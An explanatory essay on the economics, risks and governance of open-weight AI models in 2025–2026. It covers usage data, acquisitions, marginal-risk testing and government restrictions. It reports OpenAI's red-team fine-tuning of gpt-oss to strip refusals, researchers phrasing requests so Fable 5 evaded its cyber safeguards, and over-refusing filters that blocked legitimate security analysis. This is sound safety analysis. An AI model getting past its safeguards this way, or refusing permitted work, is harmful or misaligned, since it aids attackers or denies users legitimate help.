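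OpenRouter lets developers switch between models without signing up with each company, so it is a good place to observe which models customers choose. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue used its data to estimate how much customers could save by switching from closed models to equally good open ones. Closed models had about 80% of the usage, although open models reached around 90% of their performance and cost 87% less on average. Extending this to the whole market, Nagle and Yue estimated the unrealised saving at about $25 billion a year.

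This estimate of what customers could save is probably too high. Test scores leave out the certificates and guarantees that large companies often want from a supplier. Switching takes engineers' time, and a sudden move to open models would increase hosts' demand for chips and might raise their prices. Still, a gap this large suggests that many customers were paying for a familiar name or hadn't looked at the alternatives.

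Usage has since moved toward open models. On 3 August 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led weekly requests on OpenRouter for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens that month had open weights. IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026) reports that OpenRouter's traffic reached about 790 trillion tokens in October, 37% more than in September.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however. The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* explains that the service became popular mainly as a way to reach open-weight models, and Mozilla's figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These figures are good evidence that developers who can switch easily will do so for a lower price, but they don't establish that open models have most of the wider market.

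### Bond yields around model releases

Financial markets provide more indirect evidence. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined how US government bonds moved around 47 model releases (23 open and 24 closed) between late 2022 and 2025. A bond's yield is the annual return investors get for lending. In theory, long-term yields should rise when people expect to be much richer in the future, because they have less reason to save.

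Björkegren extended a study by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who had found that yields fell around the leading labs' releases, nearly all of which were closed. He followed yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open one. When he pooled all the releases, the two movements roughly cancelled out.

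The 47 releases came within about three years, so an average trading day falls within the windows of about two of them. Björkegren therefore also used a regression that estimates the typical change for each day before or after a release, subtracts the general trend and adds up the results. The regression assumes that the effects of overlapping releases add together. The pattern was similar, and it didn't depend on how good the models were or, among the open releases, on whether a Chinese lab had made them.

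One explanation is that investors expect the gains from open models to spread more widely through the economy. Another is that open models lead more companies to borrow to build their own systems. Björkegren does not claim to know which is right and acknowledges that the effect may not come from AI at all. The method works only if labs' release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds, and with only a few dozen events, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the trend.

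This is weak evidence about competition, since a bond yield doesn't measure what labs can charge. Falling share prices for American AI companies after open releases would be more direct evidence. Björkegren found hints of this, but the data was too noisy for a firm conclusion. Sales data is more useful. He cites Demirer and colleagues (2025), who found that the market shares of open and closed models in one marketplace rose and fell with their relative prices and abilities, as one would expect if the two compete.

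### Who supplies open models

If a handful of developers make nearly all the open models that people want, users depend on those developers for the next release. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues measured developers' shares of 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face. Google, Meta and OpenAI had once dominated, but their share had fallen sharply. Independent developers and community groups had gained, many of them by compressing or adapting other people's models. In the year to August 2025, the latest in the data, Chinese developers had about 17% of downloads and American companies about 16%. Longpre and colleagues warned that the rise of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen might be the start of a new concentration.

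Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times, while a host may download a model once and serve it to millions of people. OpenRouter's figures measure use more directly, and they look more concentrated. Seven of the eight open-weight models in its top ten in August 2026 came from Chinese developers.

Chinese developers don't necessarily get most of the money. When an American company hosts a DeepSeek model on Nvidia chips, it owes DeepSeek nothing because the model's licence is permissive. K3's licence does entitle Moonshot to some payment. A dominant developer of open models can't raise the price of weights it has already released, but it can set new terms for later releases.

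### The sales of Hugging Face and OpenRouter

Distributing models has become valuable enough for two much larger companies to buy into the business. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 18 million people use the platform to share over 3 million models. He promises that it will remain open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips.

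Nvidia could keep this promise and still gain an advantage over its competitors. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) points out that Nvidia will learn which models are becoming popular and which datasets customers download, which would help it decide what chips to design next. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), critics worry that Nvidia could make models on the platform run fastest on its own hardware. Other chip makers use Hugging Face to test and promote their products, and may not want to rely on a platform that their main competitor owns.

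Stripe, which processes online payments, announced in August that it was buying OpenRouter, and the deal closed on 10 November. Stripe didn't disclose the price, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites press reports ranging from $7.5 billion to more than $8 billion. Investors had valued OpenRouter at about $1.3 billion in May. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* observes that Stripe already handles payments for companies that sell AI models and now also helps customers choose among those models.

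OpenRouter's position seems easier to challenge than Nvidia's would be. A developer who dislikes how OpenRouter directs requests can contract with a host directly, and Stripe doesn't sell models or chips it would want to favour. Replacing Hugging Face, by contrast, would mean persuading millions of people to publish elsewhere. Both purchase prices fit the theory that profit moves away from free weights toward whatever remains scarce, though a purchase price reflects what the buyer hopes to earn rather than what the business earns now.

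### Antitrust action

Competition law could limit how much the owners of scarce complements gain. Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the US Department of Justice has asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform to harm rivals. Officials are also looking into Nvidia's earlier conduct, including whether it offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment. The inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to no action.

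Regulators can block a purchase or attach conditions to it. Other chip makers could rely more on Huang's promise if regulators wrote it into a binding order that also banned passing Hugging Face's usage data to Nvidia's sales and design teams. Someone would have to monitor compliance for years, and unequal technical support is harder to detect than outright exclusion of competitors.

The Android case shows that competition law can restrict the terms a company sets around free software, though the restriction may come late. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser if they wanted its app store. The Commission objected to the conditions attached to the app store, and Android's code could stay as open as before. By then, Android phones had been on sale for a decade, and most of the world's phones ran Android.

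Antitrust action also can't produce more chips. If Nvidia earns high profits because demand exceeds supply, removing an unfair condition will help its competitors sell their own chips, but prices will stay high until somebody makes enough of them.

### Sharing the profits

Benefit-sharing schemes let companies earn large profits and redistribute part of them. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would agree to share enormous profits before they know whether they will earn them. The expected cost of signing is low at that stage because the company will probably never have to pay.

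World output is well over $100 trillion a year, so the clause's threshold of about 1% of that means annual profits of more than $1 trillion, which no company has ever earned. Open releases make any lab less likely to reach that threshold, because competition among the companies that host the models passes much of the gain to users. Any large profits may go to a chip maker or cloud company that never signed the clause.

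A tax on profits has the advantage of applying to whichever company ends up with the money, but the benefits may stay in one country. The United States could tax Nvidia heavily and spend everything at home, and a country without an AI industry would receive nothing. The Windfall Clause is meant to benefit people everywhere, but it relies on companies volunteering and then keeping their word. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything above that for the non-profit. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received a stake of about 26% instead.

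Money from such a scheme would buy more access if it were spent on models with open weights. At the July 2026 prices, again ignoring the charge for input, $1 million spent on access for schools or clinics could buy 40 billion tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.8, or about 67 billion from Kimi K3. If a host could run K3 for $7 per million tokens and Moonshot waived its share for charitable use, the same money could buy up to 143 billion.

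## Danger as a limit on what is released

A lab may withhold a model it thinks is too dangerous to release to the public, even if publishing it would win customers and goodwill. As early as 2016, OpenAI's founders expected to close their research for this reason. In 2026, labs whose models are good at cyberattacks have begun releasing those models to selected organisations first, and sometimes to no one else.

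### What a lab cannot undo

A company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, block a customer, fix a fault for everybody at once or withdraw the model. It loses these powers over any copy that people download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model, but existing copies still work and their owners can pass them on. Hosting companies know which models their customers run and could help look for abuse, but nobody can monitor a model on a private computer. Licences don't offer much protection either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

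Anyone with enough skill can also remove the safeguards that a developer trained into a model and share the altered copy with people who lack that skill. Some users weaken the safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for ordinary work, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). If the developer later publishes a corrected version, each user decides whether to install it.

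Once a lab releases a model's weights, it can't take them back. A lab that is unsure how dangerous its model is therefore has a reason to wait, since it may know more in six months and will still be free to publish. The people who would have used the model go without it during that time, so waiting makes sense only if the possible harm is serious.

### The marginal-risk test

Almost any general tool can help a criminal, including a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how much a release adds to what an attacker could already do, which they call its marginal risk. They think that anyone who assesses the danger of open models should work through six steps:

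1. Name the threat, the people behind it and the resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two threats in early 2024. The first was automated discovery of software flaws. Attackers had used tools for this for years, and defenders could run the same tools on their own programs and repair the flaws first. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models this way, so they judged the marginal risk to be low. The second threat was fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software could already produce these, but open image models made it much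 easier for people without special skills, and there were already victims. Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk considerable. Restricting the models was no longer realistic because they could run on a laptop or a phone. Kapoor and colleagues thought the most practical defence was to act against the distribution of the images and of models made specially to produce them.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six were not necessarily wrong, but none was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the danger.

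The test's result depends on what the release is compared with. A model might help an attacker much more than a web search would, but little more than a closed model with weak safeguards. The result also goes out of date. The low 2024 rating for software flaws assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Open-weight models have since come within months of the leading closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, so that rating is a poor guide to current models.

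Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't settle whether to publish a model. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests, but that rate is not very informative if strangers can retrain the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained one version to be as good as possible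 at biology and another to be as good as possible at hacking. They did not publish either version.

OpenAI rates a model's ability in biology as "High" if the model gives beginners meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. It had judged its closed model o3 below that level, so o3 served as a reference point.

| Test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
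|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the strongest, often by a small margin |
| Four biology tests from the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Hacking competitions | Worse | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on networks | Both scored zero without hints | Not compared |

The biology version did better than human experts on some written questions but worse at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The hacking version was barely better than the original. Most of its failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as managing time and persisting with a task, and gpt-oss already had a lot of training in those skills.

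According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other model that people could already download did about as well as the ordinary gpt-oss.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate because it shows roughly what a well-funded attacker would end up with. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple, so someone else might get further. On the other hand, they did not retrain the models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba in the same way, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and therefore overestimated what gpt-oss added.

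They also checked a possible safeguard, filtering hazardous material out of the training data. OpenAI had removed about half of some of the biology material from gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not filtered this way. Tse and colleagues nevertheless call data filtering one of the most durable defences, because in recent studies models trained without the hazardous material resisted harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards after training. Both findings could be right, since removing half the material still leaves a lot of it. Even after thorough filtering, a model can use dangerous information that somebody supplies later.

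### How small additions accumulate

Wallace and colleagues warn other developers not to rely on marginal risk alone, since a series of releases could become dangerous without any single large step. Suppose a model is seriously dangerous if it scores 70 on some test, and the best open-weight model scores 50. A lab that releases a model scoring 53 can truthfully claim to have added only three points. If every later release adds three more, the seventh release scores 71, and each lab can make the same claim.

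The test also allows the least careful lab to set the baseline. Once one company has published a dangerous model, another company's equally dangerous model adds almost no marginal risk. Özcan and colleagues note that, in practice, one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening stronger ones later. That position is consistent, but it requires a limit on absolute risk, which a comparison with the previous release doesn't provide.

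The margin that OpenAI found in 2025 may already be gone. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by the four to eight months that most estimates give for other abilities, one would have matched ChatGPT Agent by spring 2026. The lag in biology could be quite different, but a lab publishing a strong model today could not simply rely on the gpt-oss result.

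### Bostrom's argument about racing

Bostrom also objects that openness can shrink the leading lab's lead and leave it less time for safety work, even if nobody misuses a model. He was thinking about AI far more capable than people, and about the problem of making it do what its designers intend. Suppose the necessary safety work takes six months and can be finished only once the rest of the system exists. A lab with a two-year lead can stop to do the work, but a lab with a one-month lead will lose its lead if it stops, perhaps to a competitor that skips the work.

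The same problem arises if safety makes a system less useful. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A lab with a large lead could accept the slower system while it looked for a better method or sought an agreement with its competitors. In a close race, it might have to give up either the safeguards or the lead. Openness makes the race closer because it gives every developer the same algorithms.

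Open publication also increases the number of developers near the frontier, and so the chance that at least one of them will be reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for three developers, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

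People who want to spread AI widely are hoping for a close race of this kind, and Bostrom recognised that it makes a single group less likely to monopolise the benefits. But he doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. If developers build them from the same published code, the systems may all have the same flaw.

Supporters of openness can reply that closed labs race too. If a two-month lead is as valuable as Mark Zuckerberg says, a leading lab couldn't pause for six months even if every open-weight model disappeared. This makes openness a smaller part of the problem than it seemed in 2017, though it could still shrink an already small lead.

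Bostrom's argument also applies better to methods than to weights. A paper that describes a new training method may help the leader's nearest competitor, whereas the weights of a model that is four months behind mostly help developers who are further back. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that the risk is greater with open weights than with closed release.

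### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, reports circulated that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla, signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Willison reports in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that it had 235 signatories by 2 August, including OpenAI.

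The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues against a ban for two main reasons. The first is that closed models can also fail or be broken into, and outsiders may be unable to tell, whereas many independent researchers can examine an open-weight model and find its faults. The second is that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to find weaknesses and respond.

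The argument about scrutiny is strong for finding faults, since some safety research is impossible without the weights. Fixing the faults is harder. The letter compares open models with open-source software, but a programmer can usually correct the lines that cause a mistake, while nobody yet knows how to make that kind of repair reliably to a model's weights. Even if a repaired version were released, many users would keep their old copies.

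Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on the threat. A company can use a model to search its own software and repair a flaw within days. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that biology may be different, because a sufficiently capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while protecting the population would take years even in the best case. If he is right, giving everybody the same model would favour attackers, because access to it would not let defenders make and distribute vaccines as fast as they repair software.

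Amodei wrote this in a statement on why he disagreed with parts of the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called Anthropic the only frontier lab that had declined to sign, after Google and OpenAI joined. In the statement, Anthropic says that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and it describes those without dangerous capabilities as a public good. Amodei thought a ban on American businesses would be useless against criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

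- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- It should act against large-scale distillation of closed models.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. To be effective, he added, the testing would need to be global and include China.

Critics saw commercial motives in Anthropic's position. The Next Web quotes one who said that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". Anthropic would benefit if chip controls and limits on distillation slowed its Chinese competitors. But the ban that Amodei opposed would have helped it more directly, and the tests he wants would apply to Anthropic's own models. The letter's signatories also have commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, and several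 other signatories make or host open-weight models. OpenAI and Google have less to gain from open weights, but signing required little of them because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

### The White House decision of August

President Trump signed an executive order on 3 June that required a framework for testing advanced models before release. Officials showed the framework to AI companies on 4 August. According to Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, the White House does not plan to publish it, so the public account comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

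Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework applies only to closed models with the most advanced capabilities and national security risks, though the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Participating companies submit a model for a 30-day government review. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Fung's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that officials confirmed Chinese open-weight models would not have to undergo the tests.

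The government will therefore test only models that their owners could still withdraw, which excludes open models. A practical reason is that the framework is voluntary, and Moonshot has little reason to seek the US government's approval. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) defends the exemption, arguing that open and closed models have different lifecycles and security properties, and that identical rules would produce paperwork without equal protection.

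That explains the treatment of Moonshot better than the treatment of American developers. The government could invite Meta or OpenAI to submit an open-weight model before publication, when a test would be most useful because the company can still decide against release. Officials seem to have recognised this, as they said they were considering extending the scheme to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*). Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said on LinkedIn that the underlying problem was the lack of a predictable process set out in law. He argued that a voluntary scheme for closed models alone puts all the uncertainty on a handful of companies (quoted in TechCentral.ie).

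### Release in tiers

Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI developed the framework by Tse and colleagues. Developers who follow it assess the most dangerous version of a model that a well-resourced outsider could make, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and then place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | When a model belongs there | What the developer does |
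|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable, even from altered versions | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further precautions | Releases the model in stages, limits it to chosen users, or hosts it while deciding about the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a line set in advance, for example on biological threats | Suspends the release |

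Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. The developer of a closed model can admit careful users and exclude others, but published weights are available to everyone at once, from ordinary users to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer. Tse and colleagues also take society's defences into account, so a model that is too dangerous to publish now could be safe to publish after software companies have repaired the flaws it can find.

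Z.ai used this kind of staged release for GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through the API, and Z.ai published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders a head start and eventually let everybody download the model. However, Z.ai's business relies on open releases, and no outside body enforces the framework or decides which zone a model belongs in. If a developer puts a model in the green zone by mistake, it can't take the weights back, so the framework leaves hosts, users and others to deal with the problem.

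### Structured access as a route to broad access

Structured access means giving chosen users defined uses of a model without giving them its weights. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use its cyber models early to find and fix security flaws. These organisations don't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, and the public can benefit without using the models. If one of the organisations repairs a flaw in a widely used program, everybody who installs the repair is safer. The public can benefit in the same way from AI for drug discovery, an example given by Seger and colleagues.

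| Form of access | Who decides who gets it | Can users run it independently? | Can they change it freely? | Can the owner withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app or interface | The owner, usually with few conditions | No | No | Yes |
| Structured access | The owner, by selection | No | No | Yes |
| Controlled download | The owner, by selection | Yes | Yes | Not reliably |
| Open weights | Nobody, once they are public | Yes | Yes | No |

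With a controlled download, a lab gives the weights only to approved users, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3. These users gain much more freedom, but any of them can pass the files on. Meta limited its first Llama model to approved researchers in early 2023, but copies soon circulated without its permission.

Users with structured access can do only what the owner allows. They can't keep using the model after the owner closes the programme, or take it to a cheaper host. Structured access also makes research harder. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed developers regularly retire models, which prevents other researchers from repeating earlier experiments, and that safety filters can block legitimate work. One group of researchers, for example, needed an unfiltered model to simulate how people behave online, including the abusive things they write.

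The choice of users matters at least as much as these restrictions. A company that picks its own partners may well choose large customers and well-known institutions, because they are easy to check and are responsible for important systems. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program might need the model just as much and have no way to prove it. A lab could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria, allowing appeals, and letting a public body choose some of the users. Outsiders would then have some say in who gets access, although the lab could still end the programme.

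Structured access is therefore a reasonable way to spread the benefits of a model that is too dangerous to publish, but people outside the chosen group depend on the work of those inside it. A small hospital outside the programme would have to wait for others to find and repair the flaws in its software, or search for them itself with an open-weight model several months behind the restricted one.

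## Who controls advanced AI when weights are public

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has control that no customer of a closed lab has, because the developer can't switch the model off and the hospital can fine-tune it. But the hospital has no influence over the developer's next model, and a government or company with more chips can run thousands of copies of the model the hospital uses.

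### Five kinds of control

Control over AI consists of at least five powers, which needn't belong to the same people.

| Power | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| To use the model | Customers the owner accepts | Anyone with suitable hardware or a willing host |
| To cut others off | The owner, or a government that can give it orders | Nobody, if users run their own copies |
| To decide what the model will and won't do | The owner | The lab at first, then anyone able to fine-tune a copy |
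| To decide what to build next | The lab | The lab |
| To run far more copies than anyone else | The owner | Whoever has the most chips |

After a lab publishes a model's weights, another company may use the model more than the lab does. For example, a cloud company with more chips than Moonshot AI could run more copies of Kimi K3 than Moonshot can, if the two agreed on a licence.

Control over a model's behaviour matters most when safeguards block legitimate work. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* (2026) describes a break-in at Hugging Face in July. American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code, so investigators used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions.

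People who rely on a host have less protection because a government can order the host to drop the model. They can still switch to another host, perhaps in another country.

### The restrictions of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to a leading closed model for the first time. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

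Researchers at Amazon found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

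Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after the suspension began.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, because the government had asked it to. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the group comprised around 20 organisations, all approved by the government, and that OpenAI didn't name them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them. OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after the government had evaluated it.

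| Who | What they lost | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign users of Fable 5 | All access, under the order | 1 July |
| American users of Fable 5 | All access, because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners | 1 July |
| Selected American organisations with Mythos 5 | All access | 26 June |
| Other Mythos 5 partners | All access | 1 July or later |
| People waiting for GPT-5.6 | Nothing they already had | July |

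Anthropic argued that the order achieved very little. When it repeated the Amazon researchers' test, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Those models included Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but if Anthropic is right, the order took Fable 5 away from law-abiding users while anyone could still get the same help elsewhere. According to The Next Web, about 100 cybersecurity leaders also complained in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders.

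Fable 5 also returned with a new filter that Anthropic had worked on with the government. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic admits that it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Customers had no say in the change, whereas somebody running GLM-5.2 on their own server could have ignored a new filter from Z.ai, or any order Z.ai received to stop use of the model.

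The government didn't try to restrict an open-weight model that month, so the episode is little evidence of how well one would withstand restriction. An order to American hosts would affect most users of large models, because they don't have the hardware to run the models themselves. Officials also have reason to expect that orders to closed labs will work again. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

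### What the traffic data shows

Some users started looking for alternatives. Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a company that makes AI music tools, told Dawn that losing Fable 5 was "a powerful moment" for seeing open source as an alternative. It is harder to establish how many people switched because of the restrictions.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses weekly traffic on OpenRouter to examine who controls advanced AI when weights are public. The table shows each developer's share of the tokens that users sent to models.

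| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The post's conclusion that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost is more specific than the figures support. Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points from the week of the Fable 5 launch, but by 1.5 from the week before it. Because total traffic grew from about 24 trillion tokens a week to 32 trillion, Anthropic handled more text at the end of June than at the beginning. MiniMax, which also publishes weights, lost more of its share than Anthropic did after the launch week, so GLM may have won many of its users from other open-weight models.

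The claim that GLM rose from nothing is also exaggerated. The post's own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2% of the total. GLM-5.2 came out only days after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, and a cheap, capable new model would probably have attracted users even without the withdrawal.

The software company Vercel runs a similar service, AI Gateway, and its monthly figures cover a longer period.

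| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% | Not yet released |
| June | 29% | Under 4% | Available for four days |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | Available |
| August | 56% | 14% | Available |

The figures for April and June come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and those for August from TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. The share of open-weight models grew faster after Fable 5 returned, when it should have stopped growing or fallen if the suspension had been the main reason for using them. People may have drawn a lasting lesson from June, but Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* gives a simpler explanation, that companies facing rising bills moved some of their work to cheap Chinese models. The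 trend was also older, since Dawn's figures show that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June.

Anthropic seems to have recovered quickly. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5's daily traffic returned almost exactly to its earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before, but most would probably have been new in any case, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only four days before the suspension. Anthropic's share of spending on the service fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, then returned to 65% in July.

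Neither service can track what people run on their own machines. Someone who reacted to the suspension by downloading GLM-5.2 and buying a server would be missing from both sets of figures, even though that person gained the most independence. The data is good evidence that users had alternatives in June, but weak evidence that the government caused them to switch.

### Testing the case for giving everyone AI

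OpenAI's founders had a more ambitious aim than protecting customers from a suspension. Musk's argument in 2015 was that if everybody had AI, no person or small group could use it to dominate the rest. This depends on three assumptions:

- People with equal access to AI have roughly equal power.
- Many weaker users can keep a stronger one in check.
- Defence keeps pace with attack.

Suppose a newspaper and a government download the same weights. The newspaper can afford to run 10 copies of the model at once, and the government can run 10,000. The newspaper relies on a messaging program with 50,000 files of code, and both search it for security flaws. If each copy checks five files an hour, the government finishes in an hour and the newspaper in about six weeks. For most of those six weeks, the government could be reading messages from the newspaper's sources through flaws the newspaper hasn't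 found yet.

A newspaper and a government with equal access to a model get equal help with a task that one copy can do, such as explaining a contract. In a contest between them, the side with more copies has an advantage. A thousand times as many copies won't always bring a thousand times the power, because copies of one model tend to miss the same flaws and a court case can benefit from only so much legal research. The newspaper is much better off than if only the government had the model, so publication reduces the inequality between them but doesn't remove it.

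A thousand newspapers with 10 copies each could match the government's 10,000, but they would have to agree on what to check, divide up the files and share the results. If only one in twenty joined in, the government would have 20 times as many copies. Using the same model makes cooperation easier because one newspaper's tools will work for the others. But a government can simply give an order, and it can act in secret before anyone knows there is something to check.

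Whether the assumption about defence holds depends on the technology. Even in software, an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to repair all of them. Defence may be harder in biology, as Amodei argued, and Bostrom gives an extreme case in which it becomes cheap to engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment but remains prohibitively expensive to protect against it. If many independent groups could make the microorganism, he expects that somebody would eventually release it, whether by accident, in a war or as blackmail. Giving everyone the same AI wouldn't help, since nobody could afford to build a defence.

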